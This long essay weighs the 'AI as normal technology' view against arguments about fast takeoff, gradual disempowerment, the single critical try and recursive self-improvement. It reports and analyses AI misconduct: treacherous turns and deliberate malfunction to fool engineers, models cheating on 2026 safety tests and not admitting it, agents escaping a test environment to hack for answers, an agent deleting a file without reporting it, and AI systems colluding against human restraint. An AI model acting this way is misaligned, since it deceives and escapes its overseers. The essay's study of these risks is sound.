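More than a billion people now use AI, and no earlier general-purpose technology reached that number so soon after its first mass-market product. Narayanan and Kapoor give such counts little weight. Their guide distinguishes deployment, which makes a product available, from diffusion, which depends on how long people use it and what for. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), the writer Lee Vinsel examined how people were using AI and found the process so ordinary that it was boring.

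The guide concedes that the sense of being overwhelmed has a real cause, though its authors first attributed it to a cognitive bias. Early internet users got used to the technology over several years as computers became cheaper, whereas a new AI capability reaches everyone at once, and people have to keep deciding whether to use it.

American productivity figures look ordinary so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), reports that output per hour rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, a rate at the low end of its range over the previous two years. If AI were already doing a large part of the country's work far better than people can, growth should be higher. AI may still have contributed, since growth might have been lower without it.

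Driverless taxis have made more visible progress. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), and its own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have. But Americans make roughly a billion trips a day, so Waymo provides at most about one in ten thousand. On 11 November 2026 California barred its cars from freeways after several of them drove into a construction closure, and Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide. This shows that a regulator can quickly restrict a widely used AI product. The case fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account well, though the cars' safety record makes some of the delay look harmful.

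The evidence on young workers is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen (Banque de France, *Generative AI*, 2026). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026). A firm that needs fewer people can stop hiring beginners long before it dismisses anyone, so total employment may be one of the last figures to change.

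Experienced workers have mostly kept their jobs. The journalist Derek Thompson, who admires the essay but doubts its optimism about risk, notes that radiologists' employment and wages are still rising. Narayanan says translators' employment has stayed roughly stable, though his 2025 essay with Kapoor had listed translation among the few occupations with substantial losses. He thinks coding was only about a third of a software engineer's work before AI reduced that share. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result.

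Companies also keep people involved because AI is unreliable. Narayanan's team compared models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An AI agent with 70% accuracy might complete the same seven tasks out of ten every time, and an employer could safely assign it those seven. If it instead has a 30% chance of failing at any task, someone has to check all ten. The comparison predates the models released in the autumn, so the gap may have narrowed since.

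People disagree even about how widely AI is used now. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and one of its members, a doctor, finds the figure realistic. The guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The two surveys probably asked about different things, and both are too old to describe 2026.

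Overall, the economic data favour Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of gradual change. The data are weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the AI Futures Project doesn't expect the danger to come from the average employer.

### The fastest adopters

The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, and that studies of courts and hospitals cover only the most cautious users. In July 2025 the social network X released an untested update to its chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and produced violent abuse for hours. The company took Grok down briefly, and after it was restored, millions of people kept asking it factual questions. Individuals can also bypass a cautious institution, as doctors do when they consult a chatbot without waiting for their hospital to buy one.

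A simple calculation shows why the boldest users might matter most. If each of 1,000 organisations independently has a 1% chance of handing an unsafe system dangerous powers in a given year, the chance that all of them refrain is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. At least one is therefore nearly certain to hand over such powers, even though almost all of them behave responsibly.

The danger from reckless organisations depends on how much harm a single one can do. If a hospital installs a poor diagnostic tool, its own patients suffer and other hospitals can learn from the mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that most of the harm from a country's badly regulated products would stay within that country. The AI Futures Project is chiefly worried about AI companies, governments and armed forces, whose mistakes could spread much further. It mentions $800 million in contracts between the US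 Defense Department and four AI companies, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. The survey is weak evidence of danger, because someone can draft memos with a chatbot without giving it any authority. But Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so their argument gives no reason to worry less about armed forces.

### Danger inside the laboratory

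Takeoff could be fast even if diffusion is slow, because AI companies face few of the obstacles that slow down everyone else. Their staff are experts, they need no customer's approval, and they can use a new model in their own research as soon as it is ready. That model could help build a better one, which could help build a better one still, in a process called recursive self-improvement. This could in principle produce superintelligence while hospitals were still running trials of much older models.

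According to *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), the Anthropic Institute used internal figures in May 2026 to argue that AI was already accelerating AI development. How far this acceleration will go is much less certain. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project sees a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. The researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance at about 20%.

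Narayanan and Kapoor have taken recursive self-improvement more seriously over time. In their 2025 guide, they wrote that the field was nowhere close to it and that it would not lead to superintelligence anyway, because the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the laboratory. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement is achieved. By July 2026 Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and he thought companies might achieve some kind of self-improvement in the laboratory. He stressed that the term could mean very different things, from an AI system trying thousands of small adjustments and keeping those that work to one replacing the creativity of the entire worldwide research community.

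He expected AI to improve fastest at tasks with checkable answers and doubted that it was close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Lean users then certified. This makes his doubt harder to sustain for mathematics, though proofs are also unusually easy to check. AI research may be different. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that expert reviewers clearly rejected papers that leading AI agents had written about open-ended research problems. The three researchers have founded an organisation that will repeat such tests as models improve.

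Narayanan's main reply is that even if self-improvement succeeds, intelligence can't remove obstacles in the outside world. A superintelligence might design a cancer drug in a day, but doctors would still need years of clinical trials to learn whether it worked. This is a strong argument against expecting sudden benefits but a much weaker one against expecting sudden harm, because a system doesn't need clinical trials or customers to steal money or break into a power grid. Kapoor and Narayanan make the same point about human attackers, and it applies equally to a misaligned system that escapes from a laboratory. Harm can also occur before a product is launched. The agents that acted against real people and organisations in July 2026 did so during a security test.

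They can answer that an escaped system would meet the same defences as a human criminal, and that its developers would be watching it from the start. Both points may be right, but neither depends on slow diffusion. If the danger comes from inside a laboratory, the people responsible for security gain no extra time from the decades that other organisations need to adopt AI.

### How slow change could defeat adaptation

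The argument so far assumes that people adapt better when change is slow. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) denies that slow change is enough, and describes how humanity could permanently lose power over its own future without a fast takeoff or any AI system that sets out to seize control.

They start by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. An employer who needs workers has to pay them and treat them tolerably well. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, the employer needs fewer workers, and a firm that keeps people on out of kindness risks losing to one that doesn't. Wages shrink as a share of income. People have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what people want. More and more production serves other companies, governments and AI systems.

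A similar change weakens people's influence over the state. Governments now depend on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and rulers who lose that cooperation struggle to govern. Some governments with large oil revenues already depend less on taxpayers and feel less pressure to listen to them. A state that taxed AI companies, administered its laws with AI and defended itself with machines would depend on its people even less. Elections might continue, but officials would have weaker reasons to respect the results, and AI would make protest easier to monitor and suppress.

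People have always made and passed on their own stories, customs and ideas, and this has limited how far a culture could drift from human needs. If AI systems write most of what people read, choose what they see and provide much of their company, ideas could instead spread because they suit the systems or their owners. People might even come to see their loss of influence as natural or fair.

The three changes can reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying, governments that depend on those companies for revenue will hesitate to restrain them, and a public that gets its opinions from AI may not object. All of this can happen without anyone breaking the law, and with every AI system doing what its owner asked.

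Competition could drive the process even if most people dislike it. Suppose that companies run almost entirely by AI start with 10% of an economy's output and grow by 10% a year, while companies run by people grow by 2%. The AI-run companies would produce half of all output after about 29 years and 90% after about 58, which is slow enough for several generations of politicians to anticipate the change.

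A fall in workers' share of income could be a sign of the first step. The International Business Times, in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The year is on track to be the first since records began in 1929 in which workers receive less than half. Their share was falling well before generative AI appeared, so AI can't be the only cause, and a fall of this size is far from disempowerment.

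The best reply is that people can keep power without being needed for work. Pensioners in most rich countries do little paid work, yet they own a great deal of property and politicians court their votes. If AI systems faithfully serve their users, people could own shares in the new companies, tax the rest, refuse to hand over certain powers, and have expert advisers warn them when their influence was slipping. Narayanan thinks a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy, even if the systems were aligned, and he wants to prevent it through politics. Slow change would give voters many chances to do so.

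This reply shows that disempowerment isn't inevitable, but avoiding it depends on people acting early. Pensioners are secure partly because the state still needs their working-age children, who expect to grow old themselves. A population in which hardly anyone was needed would have to rely on laws and property rights that it could no longer easily enforce. It would therefore have to secure these protections while it still had bargaining power, when most people had jobs and the danger looked remote. Countries would also have to resist gaining an advantage over rivals by dropping the protections first.

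## The argument that an intelligence gap and a fast takeoff would prevent adaptation

The best-known pessimists fear a disaster that would leave no chance to correct it, unlike a gradual loss of influence, which would give people years to notice what is going wrong. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares humanity's position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a more alarming case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and their colleague Rob Bensinger defended similar views in a series of posts in 2023. All four think people could build a superintelligence before learning how to control one, and might then be unable to undo the mistake.

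### How people usually learn to control dangerous machines

In January 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. Engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that attempted a moon landing succeeded. Aviation became safe in a similar way. American investigators examine every crash in detail, and fatal accidents now happen less than once in twenty million flight hours.

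Yudkowsky and Soares give both examples in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a page on their book's website. Learning from mistakes works only if enough people survive the mistake and understand the machine well enough to find out what went wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers already lack that understanding. When a model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the misbehaviour is rare, without discovering the cause. In August 2025 chatbots were still flattering their users too much, months after high-profile cases in which users had become psychotic or killed themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the developers to alchemists who watched their colleagues go mad and didn't know that mercury was the poison.

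A company can tolerate this ignorance as long as it can withdraw a faulty model and try again, but a misaligned superintelligence might be able to stop the company from withdrawing it.

### The single critical try

Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". He and Soares argue in *A Closer Look at Before and After* that at some point an AI system, or a group of them, will become able to kill everyone or resist correction. In their view, developers can experiment safely only before that point, but what they learn has to hold after it.

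Someone might test whether Bob can be trusted as a national dictator by making him mock dictator of a small town. Bob may behave well there because the townspeople are watching and can still overpower him, so his behavior there would be little evidence of what he would do with an army.

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky looks to engineering and war for precedents of errors that cannot be corrected. NASA lost the Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it should have entered orbit. Fuel vapour had most likely leaked past a valve during eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA's tests on Earth had not reproduced eleven months of weightlessness. With an earlier spacecraft, the Viking 1 lander, engineers could correct mistakes by sending new software by radio. But in 1982 an update for its battery accidentally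 overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and they could send no more corrections. Developers hope to correct advanced AI by retraining it or switching it off, but they would be equally unable to correct an error that disabled these methods.

Yudkowsky's third case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929. French generals thought a German attack through the Ardennes forest would need at least three days, and probably a week, giving them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through faster than that, and France fell. The French had spent eleven years preparing for a German attack, but they had adapted to the way the previous war was fought.

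Yudkowsky argues that developers must learn enough from weaker systems to get a large and unfamiliar project right the first time. He complains that people misread the argument, which doesn't claim that a superintelligence would win instantly, that every error would be fatal, or that weaker systems can teach developers nothing. An example with invented numbers shows how much harder it is to find every fatal flaw than to find most of them. Suppose a design has 20 independent flaws, any of which would be fatal after the critical point. If tests have a 90% chance of catching each flaw, developers will find about 18 of them, but they have only a 0.9^20, or about 12%, chance of finding all 20. To have a 90% chance of finding them all, they would need tests that caught each flaw about 99.5% of the time.

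Carlsmith is less worried by the mere fact of having only one try. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), he points out that someone who sips from a bottle of water also gets no second chance if it contains a deadly poison, but very few bottles do. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time. The moon landing worked because engineers had practised under conditions similar enough to the real ones. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay adds that Germany also had only one try in 1940 and won.

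The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects developers to learn a lot from experiments before any critical try. Sam Marks, another researcher, thinks AI systems may attempt deception before they are good at it, which would give people some practice in dealing with it. Yudkowsky would agree that such practice has value, but he disagrees with them about how well the lessons would apply to much more capable systems. His historical cases can't settle that question, since NASA has lost some probes and landed others.

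Carlsmith also thinks people may be able to avoid the simplest kind of critical try, in which one AI system could take over the world alone, by spreading power widely enough and keeping defences strong enough. But they would probably need other AI systems to help restrain the most powerful one, and would then be in danger if the systems joined forces. Blocking communication between the systems might help for a while, though Carlsmith doubts it would work on systems far more intelligent than people. Even without cooperating, many systems could overwhelm humanity if they all sought power at about the same time, for example during a war. Yudkowsky and Soares think a plan to have superintelligences police one another is implausible, and they note that people would get only one chance to find out whether it worked.

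### Good behaviour from a weak system

Safety tests would be even less informative if an AI system had a reason to behave well until it was powerful. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book, Bostrom imagines years in which driverless trucks and military drones cause occasional deaths, and better software makes them safer. People reasonably conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in isolation, find that it behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, and release it. In what Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn", the system, which cooperated while it was weak, starts to pursue its own aims once it is strong enough to succeed.

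An AI system need not plan from the start to deceive its developers. Bostrom describes a system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first, the best method is to give helpful answers and earn money. Once the system is clever enough to work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would be more effective, it has a reason to hide the idea until nobody can stop it. A different system might deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examined it would trust the next system too much.

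The value of a good test result therefore depends on whether the system can recognise a test. Suppose a trustworthy system would pass 99% of the time. If a treacherous one spotted every test and also passed 99% of the time, a pass would provide no evidence. If it spotted only half of them and failed the rest, it would have about one chance in a thousand of passing ten in a row, so ten passes would be strong evidence that a system was trustworthy.

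The legal scholar John Danaher, writing in *Minds and Machines*, compares Bostrom's reasoning to sceptical theism. Sceptical theists argue that apparently pointless suffering may serve a purpose beyond human understanding, which makes it hard for any amount of suffering to count against their belief in God. Similarly, if a dangerous system would behave exactly like a safe one, it is hard to see how any amount of good behaviour could reassure a pessimist. This is a fair complaint about anyone who treats both good and bad results as signs of danger. But researchers can look for treachery in a way that no one can look for God's purposes. They could convince a system that it has a real opportunity to seize power and watch what it does, or examine its internal workings for signs of deception.

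Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that either method would be enough, because a system that people can fool is less capable than the one they will need to trust, and a system's internal workings may change greatly as it becomes a superintelligence. These are good reasons to be cautious about the results, but not to ignore them. If researchers could still detect deception in a fairly powerful system, they might catch a treacherous turn in time to deal with it as an ordinary failure.

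### Less time to respond

So far the argument doesn't require a fast takeoff. A system that became dangerous after 30 years of steady progress could still leave people with only one try. Speed matters because a faster takeoff gives them less time to learn and prepare beforehand. If developers need six months to notice a fault, find its cause and test a correction, a 20-year takeoff gives them time for 40 corrections, while a three-month takeoff is too short for even one.

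Bostrom uses narrower categories than most later writers. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his book *Superintelligence*, he calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. In a slow takeoff, governments could negotiate treaties and set up new agencies. In a moderate one they would have to improvise with existing institutions, and in a fast one they would depend on earlier precautions. Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though *Superintelligence 6* finds his case for this unconvincing.

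Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay describes the problem in terms of control theory, which studies how to keep systems such as aircraft on course. An operator loses control when a system drifts off course faster than the operator can correct it. The French generals misjudged both speeds, because they expected the Germans to advance more slowly and their own troops to arrive sooner. A wide intelligence gap could also affect both speeds, since a superintelligence might act faster than people could follow, hide its errors, and interfere with attempts to correct them.

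### What the argument assumes about society

Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who funds AI safety work, suspected that this kind of pessimism had more to do with sociology than with computer science. He thought it assumed that people would react too late, refuse to give up profits and fail to coordinate, and that it seemed overconfident because such things are hard to predict. Bensinger (2023), in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment*, replied that he had no detailed theory of how society would behave and didn't need one.

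Bensinger calls a claim strong if it rules out a great deal and needs a lot of support, and weak if it rules out little. His strong claims are about technology. He thinks it is extremely difficult to align a very capable system, and to stop dangerous systems from spreading as software and hardware improve. His claims about society are much weaker. One is that if fifty large AI companies could use a dangerous system, at least one would. Another is that humanity doesn't reliably increase its efforts in proportion to a problem's importance and difficulty.

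Bensinger is unsure whether people will panic and ban many kinds of AI, but he doesn't expect a panic to be enough. It might delay superintelligence by five years, or by 20 if things went amazingly well, but he would still expect a catastrophe if superintelligence came in 2055 instead of 2035. An adequate response would require many unusual things to go right. Researchers would have to solve a problem unlike any they have solved before, developers would have to use the solution even if it was slow or expensive, and somebody would have to stop less careful developers. Someone can doubt that all of this will happen without knowing which part will fail. But the length of the list proves little by itself. Rockets regularly reach orbit although thousands of parts have to work, and a society competent enough to meet one of these requirements would be more likely to meet the others.

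He also argues that a society able to adapt nimbly to such an unusual problem would have started on it early and left itself a margin for error. In 2023 he saw no sign of this. That is some evidence that society won't respond exceptionally well, but people who neglect a distant danger may still deal with it well once it is close. For example, governments that had prepared poorly for a pandemic authorised Covid-19 vaccines within a year of the outbreak.

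Moskovitz raised a more serious difficulty in his response. He counts controlling who uses dangerous systems as part of the societal response, since it involves regulation, competition and cooperation between companies. How one company out of fifty would act matters only if fifty companies have such a system, and governments might prevent that by licensing developers or controlling the supply of chips. Bensinger accepts that the problem involves facts about both AI and society, but he still thinks his argument assumes little about society. That is true only if the technology is as hard to contain as he believes. His pessimism therefore depends on society more than his summary suggests, though less than Moskovitz first thought.

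These writers still think people can avoid the danger. *The Problem*, which makes a similar case for alarm, lists as a key point that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop developers from building the most advanced AI, and they insist that humanity can simply choose not to build a superintelligence.

### Schubert's objection and the arithmetic behind it

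Before that exchange, Bensinger had published a list of ten reasons for expecting AI to destroy humanity. Schubert noticed that nine concerned the nature of AI systems and only one concerned the societal response. He thought the list worked better as a warning than as a prediction. When Bensinger replied that he was uncertain about society, Schubert saw some tension between that uncertainty and his confidence in doom, and he suggested that many people would reason as follows:

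1. Whether AI leads to doom depends on the societal response.
2. It is uncertain what the societal response will be.
3. It is therefore uncertain whether AI will lead to doom, so the probability of doom isn't very high.

Bensinger agreed that uncertainty about society was one of the biggest reasons he had any hope. But he thought the necessary response was so far beyond anything civilisation had done that it was unlikely to happen.

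The arithmetic of the doctor and her patient applies here too, with more than two possible responses. If r stands for each of them, then

P(doom) = sum over r of P(r) × P(doom given r)

Two hypothetical forecasters agree on how likely each response is but disagree on how much it would help. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Societal response | Probability | Risk of doom, first forecaster | Risk of doom, second forecaster |
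| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak: voluntary safety measures and light regulation | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| Strong: strict rules for developers and a large research programme | 40% | 95% | 10% |
| Exceptional: a worldwide halt until researchers know how to proceed safely | 10% | 30% | 2% |
| Overall | 100% | about 90% | about 29% |

The first forecaster's total is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30, or about 90%. The second's is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 29%. They are equally uncertain about how society will respond, yet one thinks doom is very likely and the other thinks it probably won't happen. So the third step of the argument doesn't follow from the first two, because uncertainty about the response substantially lowers the risk only if the likelier responses would work.

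Schubert's point still limits how pessimistic a forecaster can be. Someone who gives an exceptional response a 10% chance, and thinks it would leave a 30% risk, can't consistently put the overall risk above 93%, even if every other response is certain to fail. A forecaster who is 99% confident of doom must think such a response is either extremely unlikely or would hardly help.

The same figures show why the two sides react so differently to history. Suppose new evidence convinced both forecasters that people usually respond strongly to visible dangers, and each moved 40 percentage points of probability from the weak response to the strong one. The second forecaster's estimate would fall from 29% to 13%, but the first forecaster's would fall only from about 90% to 89%, because she thinks a strong response helps very little. Successes such as the Montreal Protocol would do little to reassure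 her unless they also made her think an exceptional response was more likely. To change her mind about the risk without an exceptional response, a critic would have to show that ordinary efforts to make AI safe are likely to work.

### Whether alignment is as hard as the pessimists think

Critics answer that the first forecaster simply assumes alignment is very hard. If the risk is still 95% after strict regulation and a large research programme, nearly all of that effort must have been useless. Carlsmith similarly thinks the danger of a critical try depends mainly on how hard it is to give AI systems motives that don't lead them to seek power. If ordinary training usually produces such motives, and careful research can fix most of the remaining failures, the second forecaster's numbers are more reasonable.

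Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce "an alien mechanical mind" (quoted in Lawfare's review of their book) with strange purposes of its own. Bensinger points to the visible obstacles and the failure of earlier attempts to solve the problem, though he admits that no amount of failure can rule out a brilliant new approach. By contrast, a reader of his 2023 post argued that training on human feedback had already solved the important part of the problem, because it makes a system behave as its trainers want.

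Test results from 2026 are hard to reconcile with that reader's view. AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut that breaks the rules or goes beyond the task. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026), every model AISI examined for cheating in its cybersecurity tests attempted it. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs, and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. When AISI questioned the models, they didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they said it was wrong less than half the time, although some may have misunderstood the rules. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, as InternetUA reports in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

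In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) covers 20 models and averages each one's results over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

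Such a wide range suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. AISI drew a similar conclusion from its own tests. The Decoder reports in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026) that the institute thinks cheating depends substantially on a model's training, including alignment training, and not only on its capability. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models available, cheated least. This fits the second forecaster's view that ordinary effort helps.

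The first forecaster would not be surprised, because Bostrom's story also begins with systems that behave better as they become more intelligent. She could add that an agent with a 0.8% cheating rate would still cheat about eight times in 1,000 similar tasks. But pessimists who cite cheating as a warning can't dismiss its decline as meaningless. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that a model willing to cheat when little is at stake will cause more trouble when the stakes are higher. In research by Anthropic, which InternetUA also describes, models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways, which supports this view. If that connection holds, a fall in cheating is moderately good news, provided that developers have changed the models' inclinations and haven't merely taught them to avoid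 the kinds of cheating that testers look for. None of these models had a real chance of escaping human control for good, so the tests can't show what they would do with one.

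## How fast AI could improve and how fast institutions act

If AI systems did most of the research behind their successors, a more capable model could arrive before developers had finished correcting the last one. Researchers have debated this possibility for almost twenty years, and in 2026 several groups published measurements directly relevant to it.

### What earlier forecasters expected

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how fast AI could improve in 2008, on a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to rewrite its own software would use each improvement to find the next, and might go from below human ability to far above it in weeks or even hours. He thought a few deep insights could be enough, so a small team might do it alone. Hanson replied that innovation usually consists of many small improvements by firms that copy and trade with one another,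 which makes it hard for one project to get far ahead of the world. He also thought that intelligence depends more on a large stock of knowledge than on a clever design. The trading firm Jane Street hosted a live debate between them in 2011 and planned a new one, with other speakers, for October 2026 (Patel, *Noam Brown*, 2026).

In 2018, Christiano made the best-known case for a slower takeoff. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that could transform the world, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already worth a lot of money. He therefore expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be by far the fastest growth in history.

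Hanson and Christiano were right that progress would be visible and that no small team would pull far ahead of everyone else. The leading models come from several large companies that spend enormous sums and release new versions every few months. Hanson's emphasis on knowledge has also held up fairly well. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models on different combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better designs. But Hanson had expected computer copies of human brains to arrive before AI of comparable generality, and nobody has made one. Yudkowsky can fairly say that a few general methods have taken AI further than Hanson expected. His own prediction of a sudden jump was about AI that improves itself, so it could not be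 properly tested before such AI existed.

Christiano's forecast about world output may turn out to be wrong. The world economy grows by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years, so if superintelligence arrived in 2027, no four-year doubling would have come first. Christiano now takes that possibility seriously. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a summary of his view that puts the chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three if nobody slows down. AI has improved in steps, as he predicted, but without the economic upheaval that he thought would warn people.

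### A model of the feedback loop

In recursive self-improvement, each better model finds the next improvement sooner. But researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

A simple model makes the comparison exact. Let S be the level of the software, meaning how much capability a company gets from a fixed stock of chips, and let I be all the research effort that has gone into it so far. Then

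S = I^r

where r is the number of times the software doubles when cumulative effort doubles. If AI systems do all the research, the effort they put in each month grows in proportion to S. Each doubling of S needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but AI systems now supply effort twice as fast. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long as the last.

If the first doubling takes six months, the next five depend heavily on r:

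| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Sixth doubling | All six doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 1.1 months | 18 months |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 36 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 26 months | 86 months |

Six doublings make the software 64 times as efficient. Nobody knows whether that would be enough for superintelligence, so the table is a guide to how the pace would change, not to when superintelligence would arrive.

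Legislatures can be slower than the fastest of these cases. The EU's AI Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force, while California's law on the developers of the most advanced models took about a year. On the European timetable, a law proposed at the start of the first doubling would take effect 21 months too late if r is 2. If r is 0.7, it would take effect just as developers were finishing the fourth doubling.

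The totals also make the case of r = 2 look easier than it is. The first three doublings take 13 months, but the last three take less than five. A legislature that waited until the software was eight times as efficient would therefore have less than five months left. An agency that already has the power to halt training or withdraw a model could act within days, as California's regulators did with driverless cars. Giving agencies such powers in advance matters more when the loop is fast.

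### How large r might be

Researchers estimate r from historical data. If efficiency quadrupled while cumulative research effort doubled, r was 2. In 2024 a team at the research institute Epoch AI, which included Erdil, applied this method to several kinds of software. The team estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for some other fields, such as computer vision, but with wide uncertainty. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, used a central value of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, for the moment when AI takes over AI research.

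If the first doubling takes six months, all six would take about 27 months at the central estimate, and 14 months or 140 years at the ends of the range. The historical estimates alone therefore don't justify confidence about the speed of takeoff.

Davidson and Houlden assumed that r falls over time, because software must eventually approach the limit of what a given stock of chips can do. They estimated about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

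Critics object that AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which uses scarce chips, so having ten times as many ideas is of limited use without more chips. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and the number of chips is fixed, quadrupling labour only doubles the rate of progress. In that case, the loop accelerates only if r is greater than 2. If r is exactly 2, the six doublings take 36 months instead of 18.

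The bottleneck could be even tighter. Suppose a project needs five weeks of thinking and programming and five weeks of experiments, and neither can replace the other. An AI that does the thinking and programming ten times as fast would cut the project from ten weeks to five and a half, and even an infinitely fast one could only cut it to five.

In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how far labour can replace experiments. In one version of their analysis, labour and experiments were good substitutes, which would allow a rapid takeoff. But when they accounted for the growing size of the most advanced experiments, the two were complements, which means a shortage of chips would hold back a takeoff.

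Defenders of a fast takeoff answer that clever researchers waste fewer experiments because they can test an idea on a small model, stop a failing run early, or see that a test would be uninformative. Researchers can measure whether AI systems have this skill.

The third bottleneck is human decisions. Somebody has to choose the goal of a research programme, commit months of computing power to a large training run and judge whether a surprising result is real. A company could hand these decisions to AI too, but that would be unwise until AI was good at making them. A cautious company may therefore improve its models more slowly than it could, though this would put it at a competitive disadvantage.

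### How much AI was speeding up research in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent a small team to study Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. The team reviewed data on performance, staffing and the growth in computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. The team found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

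Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if overall progress doubled, individual researchers must have become roughly ten times faster. Models improve through more computing power as well as better software, so if only software progress sped up, it must have done so by more than a factor of two, perhaps two to three. Software progress in turn needs experiments as well as labour. If both matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, making new ones harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

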